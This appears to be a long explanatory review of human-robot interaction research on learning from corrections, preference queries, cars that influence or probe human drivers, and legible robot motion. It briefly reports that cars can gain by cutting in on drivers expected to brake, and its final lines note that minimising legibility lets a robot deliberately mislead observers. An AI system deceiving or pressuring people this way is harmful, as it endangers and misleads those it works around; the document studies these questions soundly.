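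The penalty for thirty extra centimetres is now 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points, while the penalty for a close pass is 2.2, so the robot takes the detour from now on. It behaves as the person wished, but mostly because it has wrongly learned that distance hardly matters, and it may now take long detours elsewhere. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning and try to reduce it, since people rarely push a robot precisely enough to change only the feature they care about. One remedy is to update only the weight of the feature that best explains the push. Here that feature would be the glass, although with a step size of 0.2 the person would have to push six times before the robot took the detour. In their experiments, robots that learned from pushes performed the task better and left people more satisfied.

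A robot can also learn more from several pushes together than from each one separately. A person may push the arm away from the glass and then down towards the table, and the second push may only make sense as a continuation of the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier methods for interpreting each push on its own, and proposes learning from the whole sequence.

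People also make systematic errors when they correct a robot. In his 2024 overview, *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, Gombolay describes MIND MELD, a method that learns whether a person tends to correct too late, too early, too much or too little, and compensates. He also cites evidence that people can get worse at teaching a robot when its attempts are the only feedback they get. He concludes that robots that learn from their users remain largely confined to laboratories, partly because researchers treat those users as faultless teachers.

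### Choosing what to ask

A robot can also show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. Developers now train language models on such comparisons, but a robot's user may only have the patience for a few dozen, so the robot should ask the questions it will learn the most from. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues addressed this problem in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017).

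*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) chooses the pair of trajectories whose comparison is expected to reveal most about the reward weights:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a question with two answers, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The first term measures how unsure the robot is of the person's answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the weights, because the person might be choosing almost at random.

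Suppose the table-clearing robot assigns equal probability to two penalties the person might give for passing close to the glass, 5 points and 2 points. It could ask them to choose between the straight path and the thirty-centimetre detour. By the noisily rational formula with β = 1, the person chooses the detour with probability 0.88 if the penalty is 5, and 0.27 if it is 2. The first term is 0.98 bits and the second is 0.68, so the answer gives the robot 0.30 bits of information on average. If the robot instead shows two identical paths, it can't predict the answer at all, and knowing the penalty wouldn't help. Both terms are 1 bit, so the answer gives no information.

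*APReL* (2021), a software library for these methods, describes an earlier rule called volume removal. The rule chooses the question that should rule out as many candidate weights as possible, whichever answer the person gives. Applied literally, it gives the highest score to a choice between two identical paths, because each answer appears to eliminate half of the belief.

The most informative questions may ask people to compare trajectories that no sensible robot would follow. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) addresses this by sampling several sets of reward weights from the robot's current belief and showing the best trajectory for each, so every option is a reasonable way to do the task for someone with those preferences.

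The robot also needs time to find a good question, and the person has to wait. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) reduces the wait by generating several questions at once. The robot then needs more answers in total, because it can't use the first answer in a batch to choose the second question. It also has to choose questions for each batch that differ from each other, since the highest-scoring ones are usually almost the same.

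Researchers are still working on how robots can ask fewer questions. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) addresses this problem for controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead. In numerical tests, controllers that learned from actively chosen comparisons could outperform those trained on randomly chosen ones, and came closer to matching a controller trained on a much larger set.

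### Driving among people

A self-driving car can learn from how other drivers react to it, even though they aren't trying to teach it anything. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) observe that self-driving cars usually predict where other cars will go and then keep out of their way. This approach makes the cars defensive because it ignores how people respond to what a car does. For example, if a car starts to merge, the driver behind will usually brake.

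Their car uses a reward function for human drivers that it has learned by inverse reinforcement learning. For each plan it considers, it calculates the response that would be best for the human driver, and then chooses the plan with the best outcome for itself:

chosen plan = the plan that maximises R_car(plan, driver's best response to that plan)

A car using this formula merges in front of the other driver and predicts that they will brake, whereas a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them. The optimisation also produced less obvious manoeuvres, such as reversing slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed reversing as a signal; the optimisation produced it because it changed what the driver would do. In a user study, the car's manoeuvres appeared to have the intended effects on people.

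The calculation assumes that the driver knows the car's next few moves and responds to them perfectly. It also uses a single reward function for the driver, although some drivers brake for a merging car and others don't. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) therefore have the car find out what kind of driver it is dealing with. They model a distracted driver with an attentive driver's reward function, but put less weight on avoiding collisions.

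Suppose the car assigns equal probability to the driver in the next lane being attentive or distracted. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver will carry on as before, so it gains no information about which kind this driver is. If it moves slightly towards the other lane, an attentive driver might slow down 90% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. If the driver does slow down, the probability that they are attentive rises from 0.50 to 0.82. The formula for choosing questions gives an expected reduction in entropy of about 0.40 bits for this movement. The car adds the expected reduction to its ordinary reward for driving, which includes avoiding collisions, and plans to maximise the total.

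In simulations, the car edged towards the next lane, braked lightly in front of the driver behind it, or crept into an intersection. With these probes, the car judged drivers' attentiveness more accurately than by watching alone, which sometimes led it to mistake a distracted driver for an attentive one. Sadigh and colleagues also ran a user study in which some drivers paid attention and others used their phones, and probing was again significantly more accurate. One worry is that the distracted drivers the car is trying to detect are also the least able to react safely when it brakes.

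In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) combined the two approaches and found that probing also made the car more efficient. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) gives an example of why watching may not be enough. In its simulations, a driver stuck behind the car can't go any faster than the car does, so a car that only watches infers that the driver is content with that speed. The paper's car instead tests how fast the driver wants to go, then slows down to steer drivers who want to go faster into another lane.

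Sadigh and colleagues suggest that a robot arm could probe people too, by committing to one object and seeing whether the person objects. Javdani and colleagues expected people to find this kind of testing frustrating, and Sadigh and colleagues agree that someone needs to study how people would react to it.

On the road, the people a car influences have not agreed to work with it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that this kind of planning makes cars more aggressive, since a car that expects others to brake can gain by cutting in. The paper proposes adding a penalty for the inconvenience the car causes the other driver. This penalty also helps explain recorded human driving, which suggests that people give up some advantage to be considerate to other drivers.

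## How should a robot move so that people can tell what it is about to do?

The self-driving car that reversed slightly at an intersection chose that movement based on how the other driver would respond. A robot can also choose its movements based on what people will conclude from them. If someone clearing a table with a robot can tell early which of two bottles it is reaching for, they can pick up the other one instead of waiting.

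Robot motion is legible when it makes the robot's intentions clear and predictable when it matches what people expect. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that these properties are different and often conflict, whereas roboticists had assumed that predictable motion would also be legible. Dragan and Srinivasa use handwriting to explain the difference. People scrawl in their diaries and write more carefully for other readers. A friend who opened a diary would expect a scrawl, so careful handwriting there would be legible but not predictable.

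Ordinary motion planning is designed for neither property. Dragan's thesis explains that many planners find a path by trying random movements, so the arm may take a different route each time. Others produce similar paths in similar situations but still do not account for anyone watching.

### Predictable motion

Dragan and Srinivasa model the observer's expectations with a cost function C, which gives lower numbers to paths that the observer would consider more efficient. These may not be the paths that are cheapest for the robot's motors. The most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost:

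most predictable path to a goal = the path from the start to that goal with the lowest C

In the main example, the cost C is half the hand's squared speed, added up over the whole movement. For a fixed start, end and duration, a straight line at constant speed gives the lowest C. A curved path is longer, so the hand has to move faster, and because the speed is squared, any burst of speed adds disproportionately to C.

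An observer wouldn't be astonished to see the hand stray slightly from the cheapest path. Dragan therefore assumes only that the observer expects a certain cost on average, and applies the principle of maximum entropy, as Ziebart and colleagues did for taxi routes. The result is the exponential formula again:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−C(path))

exp(−C(path)) is also the predictability score, which lies between 0 and 1. As in the taxi model, there is no separate β, because scaling C has the same effect.

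### From part of a path to a goal

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to infer it from the part of the path they have seen so far. By Bayes' rule, they need the probability that a robot with a given goal would start out this way. In principle, they could add up the probabilities of all the paths to that goal that begin with the observed part, and divide by the total for all paths from the start to the goal. The taxi model predicted destinations in this way. The sums take too long to compute for an arm with many joints, so Dragan and Srinivasa replace each sum with a term for its cheapest path, an approximation that suits quadratic costs such as squared speed. The belief then depends on how much the robot would have wasted if it were heading for each goal:

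P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−extra cost) × P(goal)

extra cost = cost so far + cheapest cost from here to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal

The extra cost is zero if the robot has so far taken the most efficient path to that goal, and large if it has taken a long detour, even assuming it moves efficiently from now on.

An example is easier to work by hand if the cost is path length. Suppose the robot's hand starts at (0, 0), the bottle it wants is at (3, 4), and the other bottle is at (−3, 4). Both bottles are 5 units away, and the observer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to want either one.

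If the hand moves one unit along the straight path, it reaches (0.6, 0.8). It is then 4 units from the true goal and 4.82 units from the other bottle. The extra distance is 0 for the true goal and 1 + 4.82 − 5 = 0.82 for the other bottle, so the belief in the true goal is e⁰ ÷ (e⁰ + e^−0.82), or 0.69.

If the hand instead moves one unit sideways, to (1, 0), it is 4.47 units from the true goal and 5.66 from the other bottle. The move lengthens the total path to the true goal by 0.47 units and the path to the other bottle by 1.66. Since it adds much more to the other path, the belief in the true goal is e^−0.47 ÷ (e^−0.47 + e^−1.66), or 0.77.

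The whole path is now 5.47 units long instead of 5. According to the exponential formula, an observer who knew the goal would consider this path 0.62 times as probable as the straight one. The robot has made its motion less predictable and its goal clearer.

### Scoring a whole path

Any path that ends at the right bottle reveals the goal eventually, so a measure of legibility has to reward paths that reveal it early. Dragan and Srinivasa average the belief in the true goal over the movement and give more weight to earlier moments:

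legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The integrals add up values over the whole movement. One choice for the weight f(t) is T − t, where T is the movement's duration. This weight falls steadily to zero as the hand arrives. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

We can approximate the score for the two example paths by checking the belief at the start and after each fifth of the journey, assuming constant speed. The weights are then 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first fifth of the sideways path takes the hand slightly past the corner at (1, 0), so the belief there is 0.78.

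| Share of the journey completed | Weight | Belief on the straight path | Belief on the sideways path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/5 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 2/5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 3/5 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4/5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weighted average | | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The sideways path scores higher because of what the observer believes in the first half of the journey. A person who has to decide which bottle to take will probably do so then.

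Researchers still use these definitions. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same score, and *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) applies a steadily falling weight to robot motion in hallways. According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), early methods relied on hand-designed cost functions, and newer ones learn legible movement from data.

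### Why the robot exaggerates

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) used the legibility score to plan paths. The robot starts with the most predictable path, represented as a series of points. It calculates how moving each point would change the score, shifts the points in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Each change also spreads to neighbouring points, so the path bends smoothly.

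When there are two possible goals, the robot's path bends away from the wrong one. Animators call this exaggeration, one of the twelve classic principles of Disney animation. Earlier roboticists had programmed such principles into robots directly. In Dragan and Srinivasa's work, the exaggeration came from the optimisation, without a rule requiring it.

In the example, the hand can raise the observer's belief in the true goal by moving closer to it or further from the other bottle. At (0, 0), the direction towards the true goal is (0.6, 0.8), and the direction away from the other bottle is (0.6, −0.8). The two directions count equally, so the forward and backward parts cancel and the sum, (1.2, 0), points straight to the side. The hand still has to reach the true goal, so its path curves.

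Dragan explains this more generally. A robot conveying its goal chooses among paths, but an observer inferring that goal compares possible goals, whose probabilities must add up to one. The most probable path to a goal is therefore usually not the one that best reveals the goal to an observer. For the first unit of the journey, the straight path is perfectly efficient for reaching the right-hand bottle, but it is also fairly efficient for reaching the left-hand one.

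How much the robot exaggerates depends on the scene. If the bottles stand closer together, at (1, 4) and (−1, 4), one unit along the straight path raises the belief only to 0.54, so the robot has to depart further from it to make its goal clear. Short reaches also need more exaggeration. If the original scene shrinks to half its size, the belief after a fifth of the straight path falls from 0.69 to 0.60, because setting off in the wrong direction would have wasted less motion. If most of the weight is on the first moments, the robot bends its path early, and in the extreme case it makes a signal at the very start.

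Exaggerating a motion sometimes doesn't help. With three bottles in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend either way would suggest one of the others. Legible and predictable motion are also the same when the efficient path to one goal rules out the other. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction* illustrates this with the two ends of a corridor.

Exaggerated motion can also bring a robot closer to things it would normally avoid. Dragan and Srinivasa tried a cost function that penalised both inefficient movement and coming near an obstacle. The most legible path passed much closer to the obstacle than the predictable one did, because passing closer made the true goal easier to tell from the alternative. A robot moving this way near a wine glass might show more clearly which bottle it is reaching for, but risk hitting the glass.

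A robot can exaggerate the shape of its hand as well as its path. Dragan's thesis describes a hand that opens wider than necessary when it is about to grasp the larger of two objects, and closes more than necessary for the smaller one. A robot that minimised the legibility score instead of maximising it would mislead the observer.

### Can people tell the difference?

To test whether real people respond like the mathematical observer described above, Dragan and her colleagues recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded those who failed a simple attention check, such as naming the colour of the robot.

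Participants watched videos of a character reaching towards one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human actor. For each character, the experimenters made one path that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility. With HERB, they kept the timing, the elbow and the fingers the same in both videos. They cropped out the human actor's head so that viewers couldn't follow his or her gaze.

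One group of participants rated predictability. They knew the goal and drew the path they expected the character's reach to follow. They then watched both paths for that character and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched their expectation. On average, they rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher.

To test legibility, other participants each watched one video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew which object the character wanted. A wrong answer scored 0, and a correct answer scored more the earlier it came. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while someone who guessed at a random moment would average 2.5.

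Both differences were statistically significant but small. In each part of the study, the type of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's responses (η² = .02). The theory had also predicted only a slight advantage for HERB's legible path, with a score of 0.67 against 0.63. The experiment therefore shows that the effect exists, but a robot's partner might not notice it in a single reach.

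The scoring has a weakness, because it doesn't account for the fact that people who guess wrong still learn the goal once the hand arrives. Dragan and Srinivasa also estimated the chance of a correct guess at each moment, assuming it starts at 50% and reaches 100% at the end. By this measure, the legible path was better throughout. The advantage was clear for the dot and for HERB, but weaker for the human actor. People who watched the actor usually guessed correctly but waited longer before answering. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations about human movement that even a small oddity makes them less confident.

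The results for predictability were less consistent across the characters. The predictable path matched expectations significantly better for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa say the same of the human actor, but their printed p-value of 0.28 is far above the usual threshold of 0.05 and does not support the claim. The figure, which Dragan's thesis repeats, may be a misprint for 0.028, but as printed, the results establish the conflict between predictable and legible motion only for the dot.

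### What people expect of a robot arm

Participants did not expect HERB's supposedly predictable path any more than the legible one. Some had drawn a straight line and others a curve that looked more like the legible path. To find out why, the researchers interviewed five people without a technical background, and each expected a different motion.

One person thought HERB's hand would have to come in from the right because it was so large that it would otherwise knock over the other object. Another also expected it to come from the right, thinking a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought the arm was too stiff for a smooth reach and would move one joint at a time, tracing two straight segments. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the last expected it to push against the other object to help it grasp the bottle.

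The formulas for predictability and legibility both depend on C, so they are only as good as the robot's estimate of what the observer expects. A straight line was a good estimate for a dot, which has no joints and no obstacles to avoid. With an arm, the observer also has to guess what the robot can do. This guess may affect which goals they consider, since someone who thinks a robot can't lift a heavy jug will give the jug a low initial probability.

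Some experience of the robot may help people predict how it will move. Dragan ran an online follow-up in which 16 people first watched HERB reach efficiently for an object in a different place. She reports that 70% then chose the straight path over the legible one as closer to what they expected. She calls this majority statistically significant, but the closest match to 70% is 11 of the 16 participants, and a majority at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

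In a larger set of experiments, Dragan showed people examples of a robot's movements and asked them to pick out its path in test situations. After seeing the examples, people were right 77% of the time when the robot's motion looked fairly natural. The examples also helped when the motion came from a less natural cost function, but accuracy rose only to 48%. When the test options included a natural path, more people chose it than the kind they had just been shown. Showing 21 or 29 examples instead of 13 didn't help.

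Familiarity with a robot's motion can also lead people to stand too close. Dragan asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could while still feeling sure that its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching examples of its motion, they stood about 19 centimetres closer. By then, five of the eight who had seen the more natural motion were too close, as were three of the eight who had seen the less natural motion. The difference between the groups is too small to mean much, but Dragan suggests that less predictable motion may sometimes be safer because it keeps people wary.

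The robot could instead learn C from the observer by asking for demonstrations of how it should move and applying inverse reinforcement learning to them. Dragan and Srinivasa consider this promising for simple robots. For arms with many joints, they call it an open problem and suggest also familiarising people with the robot.

### When exaggeration goes too far

If moving one unit sideways makes the goal clearer, moving ten might make it clearer still. In the example, a hand at (10, 0) is 8.06 units from the true goal and 13.60 from the other bottle. The formula gives a belief of 0.996 in the true goal, but the whole path is over 18 units long and the hand has gone far past both bottles.

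Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, with the squared-speed cost and two goals, moving any point on the path further in the direction from the wrong goal to the right one always raises the score. The optimisation can therefore continue forever, and the path can become arbitrarily unpredictable.

A person watching would probably decide that the robot was broken or wanted something else. The mathematical observer can't reach that conclusion, because it considers only two explanations. At (10, 0), the extra cost is 13.06 for the true goal and 18.60 for the other bottle. Both are absurdly high, but the two probabilities have to add up to one, so the observer favors the true goal, which has the lower extra cost. The effort already spent is the same for both goals, so it cancels out of the comparison. The observer's belief therefore depends only on where the hand is now relative to where it started,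 however wasteful the path has been.

Suppose we add a third explanation, that the robot wants neither bottle, and give it a fixed weight of 0.01 on the same scale as exp(−extra cost). When the hand is at (1, 0), the two bottles have weights of 0.62 and 0.19, so the chance that the robot wants neither is about 1%. At (10, 0), the weight of the true goal falls to about 0.000002, and the observer is more than 99.9% sure that the robot wants neither.

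Rather than model this third explanation, Dragan and Srinivasa set a cost limit. The robot looks for the most legible path among those whose cost stays below the limit:

maximise legibility(path), subject to C(path) ≤ cost limit

The robot raises the legibility score as before until the path's cost reaches the limit. After that, it makes only changes that improve legibility without raising the cost. In the example, if the cost is path length and the limit is 6, a hand that first moves sideways and then straight to the bottle can move at most 1.83 units sideways. The observer's belief at the point where the hand turns is 0.89, compared with 0.84 after the same distance along the straight path.

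### Finding the limit

Dragan and Srinivasa expected legibility to rise with the cost limit at first and then fall as the motion became too strange. They tested this with videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals, slowed to 28 seconds so that differences in people's reaction times would matter less. The seven versions were the most predictable path, labelled 0, and paths with limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people online and got 297 usable responses. Each person watched one video and stopped it when they felt confident about the goal, and the researchers scored the responses as before.

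The limit accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, a much larger effect than the type of path had in the first study. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the most predictable path. The average score was highest at a limit of 40.

The average stopped rising beyond 40 but did not fall significantly, even at 320. This seemed to contradict the prediction that extreme exaggeration would confuse people, but the individual responses suggested an explanation. At the higher limits, most people stopped the video near the beginning, when the dot veered to one side, and many of the rest waited until it had almost arrived. Hardly anyone answered in between, so the score could not show whether the middle of the path was confusing.

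In a follow-up study, 90 people saw the first half of a path with a limit of 0, 40 or 320, then named the robot's goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Confidence and the share of correct answers were both highest at a limit of 40. People who saw the path with a limit of 320 were significantly more likely to believe the robot was heading for neither goal.

The evidence for the drop in confidence is hard to interpret because two of the reported statistics conflict. Confidence differed significantly across the three limits (p = 0.03). But for the most important comparison, Dragan and Srinivasa report a p-value of 0.45, which would mean no reliable difference, alongside a test statistic (t = 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom) that would ordinarily give a p-value of about 0.02. The result about heading for neither goal has no such conflict (p < 0.001), and it is also more direct evidence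 that people start to consider explanations that the model leaves out.

The best limit of 40 applies to one dot in one scene, and its value depends on the units in which the robot measures cost. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn the right limit from its user or set it according to how ambiguous the scene is. A human actor would need a tighter limit than a dot, because even small oddities in the actor's movement made people hesitate.

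## Does legible motion help outside the first experiments?

In the experiments described so far, people watched a video and guessed where a hand was going. Guessing earlier doesn't necessarily help someone get more done. They may check the guess before acting on it, or the signal that helped them guess may slow the work in some other way.

### Filling tea orders with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people worked beside a two-armed robot in a mock coffee shop. Each round had four tea orders. For each order, the robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant gathered ingredients from bins of the same colour. The third order was the main test, because the two remaining cups stood close together and farther from the robot, and the participant had to tell from the robot's arm motion which one it was reaching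 for.

Each participant did one round with each of three kinds of motion. The predictable motion took the most efficient path, and the legible motion maximised the legibility score. The functional motion came from a planner that searches at random for any path without collisions. The researchers generated a few such paths and used the one with the lowest legibility score, so the functional motion was less legible than the planner's typical path. All the movements took the same amount of time.

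On the test order, participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They took much longer with functional motion than with either. On the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well because an efficient reach already made the goal clear.

Not all of the time saved carried over to the task. Fifteen participants gathered their ingredients sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). In video recordings, some people inferred the right cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. They might have stopped checking with more practice, but each round lasted only four orders.

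Participants also rated the robot on fluency, trust, comfort, capability and other qualities. Functional motion scored significantly lower than predictable and legible motion on every scale. Legible motion tended to score higher than predictable motion, but none of those differences was significant. Dragan writes in her thesis that people trust a legible robot more, which these ratings support only in comparison with functional motion. When participants had to choose, they significantly preferred legible motion to predictable motion, and 12 of the 18 liked it best of the three.

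Participants who found a motion easy to work with also said that it matched their expectations, although Dragan and colleagues had thought people would find the legible motion clearer but less predictable. Some participants called the legible motion "natural" or "direct", and some wrongly said that the predictable motion had first headed towards the other cup. The researchers conclude that people rationalise whichever motion makes coordination easier. If so, a designer can't find out what people expect from a robot by asking them after they have worked with it.

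Dragan acknowledges that the task was contrived and that people will need legible motion less as they get used to working with a robot. She doesn't expect the need to disappear, because some scenes are ambiguous however well the partners know each other. As evidence, she cites research showing that people exaggerate their movements when they work together.

### Is exaggeration the right signal?

Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) looked for that exaggeration and found little of it. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, they filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles 5 cm apart. In one condition, the experimenter across the table worked on his laptop. In the other, he watched, and the participants had to show through movement alone which bottle they wanted.

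When people tried to be clear, they took longer to reach (750 milliseconds instead of 650) and opened their hand fully earlier in the movement. They also often changed their grip, for example by taking the farther bottle from above. Only some visibly exaggerated the path, and only when one bottle was partly in the way of the other. Two people in the pilot study had exaggerated much more, but they already knew the research on legible motion.

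The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated robot arm, in every combination, and showed 30 people 96 videos of it. Viewers stopped each video when they were sure of the target. Their score was the fraction of the video they had watched, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower was better. The average was 0.53 without any cues. An exaggerated path on its own raised it to 0.63, while all four cues together gave the best result, 0.44. Exaggerating the path worsened scores only when the robot didn't also change its grip.

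This is weaker evidence against legible motion than it may seem. The exaggerated path imitated one participant's movements, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's planner works out how far to bend the path in each scene. Viewers saw the arm from a single angle on a flat screen, which made depth hard to judge. The score is also flawed because it divides the time of the guess by the length of the video, so a slower robot scores better even if people need just as many seconds to recognise its goal.

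Another experiment also supports straight paths. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues (2016) showed people a Baxter robot's arm reaching for one of many targets. According to a summary by Rutgers University, where they worked, the arm was more legible when it moved in a straight line with its gripper pointing at the target. This may be partly because, with many targets, a bend away from one neighbour can suggest another. The gripper's direction also gives observers information that a score based on the hand's path leaves out.

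*Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016) compared the rival styles. According to Kebüde and colleagues, it found that simple and straight motions could be as expressive as exaggerated ones, depending on how humanlike the robot looked, and that no style was best overall. The interviews about HERB, in which five people expected five different reaches, are consistent with this. A bend in the arm's path helps only if it lets observers distinguish the goal from the alternatives they have in mind, given what they think the robot can do.

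### Passing a robot in a corridor

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on, but may not care where it is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* tests what happens when a robot makes clear either its passing side or its destination.

If the goals are the two ends of the corridor, the efficient path is also the most legible. Suppose a robot sets off from one end towards the other, and cost is path length, as in the two-bottle example. After one metre, it has wasted nothing if its goal is the far end, but two metres, one out and one back, if its goal is the end it started from. The belief in the far end is e⁰ ÷ (e⁰ + e⁻²), or 0.88, compared with 0.69 after one unit of the straight reach for a bottle. Veering to the side would lower this belief, because it would make the trip to the far end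 longer and still waste the same two metres if the robot were going back.

Now suppose the goals are two points to the left and right of the corridor's end. A robot that drives down the middle is equally likely to be heading for either, so an observer's belief in each goal stays at 0.50. To make its passing side legible, the robot has to veer early.

The researchers built a corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long out of room dividers. Forty-five people, mostly students in their early twenties, walked back and forth in it to put stickers on an easel at each end, while a wheeled robot repeatedly came towards them. Each person met five controllers in a varied order. The first planned ordinary, collision-free motion, and the second also made its destination legible. The third signalled a randomly chosen passing side. The fourth inferred from the person's path which side they preferred and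 signalled that it would take the other, combining inference with legible motion. The fifth, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever passing side the person and robot were already moving towards.

| What the robot made clear | Competence (1 to 9) | Passing settled, seconds before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging side (Social Momentum) | 5.75 | 1.63 | 23% |
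| Side chosen to suit the person | 5.66 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Side chosen at random | 5.05 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Nothing in particular | 5.05 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 9% |

For each encounter, the researchers calculated how close the two would come if both kept their current velocity, and counted the encounter as settled once that distance stayed above 80 cm. They added this measure and the robot's share of the avoidance after seeing the main results, so both are exploratory.

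People walked more smoothly, with less abrupt changes of speed, beside all three robots that signalled a side, but they considered only the two adaptive robots more competent than the ordinary one. One participant complained that the robot with a random side "didn't adapt to my walking style". Motion that made the destination legible scored no better than ordinary motion on any of these measures, and people found it more mentally demanding than the motion of the adaptive robots.

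The participants also rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, and these ratings did not differ significantly among the five controllers. The corridor had only two ends, so the robot's destination was easy to guess.

It is less clear that communication made the difference. The robots that signalled a side also did more of the avoiding, which makes passing easier whether or not anyone reads the movement as a signal. The random-side robot's success can't come just from choosing the side people expect. People and robot passed on the customary side in 69% of all encounters, but this robot ignored the custom about half the time and still settled encounters earlier than the ordinary one. The researchers accept that for the adaptive robots they can't separate the effect of clear signalling from that of giving way.

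### When people aren't paying attention

In the second corridor study, another 45 people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered only the two adaptive controllers and the ordinary one. The listening task did distract them. They reported about twice as much mental effort as the undistracted group and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11.

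People's movements still differed between the controllers, although their ratings no longer did. Passing was settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the other adaptive controller, and 0.81 with ordinary motion. People also walked significantly more smoothly with Social Momentum than with ordinary motion, while the other adaptive controller's advantage was not significant. They may have responded to the robot's movement without thinking about it enough to form an opinion.

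The researchers predicted that legible motion would help more when people were distracted, but they found no evidence that distraction changed its effect. They used the participants from the first study as the undistracted group instead of assigning people to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The robot also moved at only 0.33 metres per second, about a third of walking pace, so even an inattentive person had plenty of time to react.

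The formula for the pedestrian's belief has a parameter for inattention, which divides the costs and so spreads the belief more evenly over the possible goals. A robot that estimated this parameter could exaggerate its motion more for someone looking at a phone, but the researchers leave that for later work.

### Showing what the robot thinks the user wants

A robot arm under shared control infers its goal from the user's commands, so the user needs to know which goal it has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* gives the example of a person steering an arm towards a tissue with a cup nearby. If the robot helps along the shortest path, its motion looks the same for either object. The user then keeps steering unnecessarily when the robot has guessed correctly, and notices a wrong guess late.

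The method scores each small movement instead of a whole path, because the user may change direction at any moment. The score compares how probable the movement would be if a noisily rational user wanted the inferred goal with how probable it would be for the likeliest alternative:

legibility of a movement = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | closest rival)

The robot multiplies each movement's legibility by a weight, subtracts the distance remaining to the inferred goal, and picks the movement with the highest total. In the two-bottle example, with β = 1, moving one unit straight towards the right-hand bottle has a legibility of 0.82 and leaves 4 units to go. Moving one unit sideways has a legibility of 1.18 and leaves 4.47 units. The robot moves sideways if the weight is above about 1.3, and straight otherwise.

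The robot then blends the result with the user's command. The user keeps most of the control until the robot is more than 60% sure of the goal, and the robot's share grows with its confidence and as the hand gets closer. This conflicts somewhat with the method's purpose, because a signal is most useful early on, when the robot's share is smallest. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely. That suits a user who has seen that the robot understood the goal, but one who lets go out of confusion also hands over control.

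Twenty people tried the method in a two-dimensional simulation and 15 with a real arm. The paper reports that participants understood the robot's beliefs better and put less effort into steering than with standard shared autonomy. The robot doesn't display its guess on a screen because, according to the paper, displays convey the information well but need extra hardware and make people divide their attention between the screen and the arm.

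The tea and corridor studies compared motion only with other motion, not with speech or gestures. In the coffee shop, the robot would have made its goal clear at once by saying "blue". Dragan and colleagues left to future work the question of when a robot should speak or gesture instead.

Other new systems let the designer choose how clear the motion should be. *Legible Shared Autonomy* describes planners based on diffusion models, which learn from example paths and generate a new one by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. These planners can produce paths that range from ambiguous to distinct, rather than only the most legible one. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, the 2025 paper that uses Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score, takes this approach. A high score shows only that the motion would inform the mathematical observer,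 and people may respond differently.

### Misleading an observer, or informing only one

A robot can use the same mathematics to mislead, by minimising the legibility score, and Dragan extends her method to deception in her thesis.

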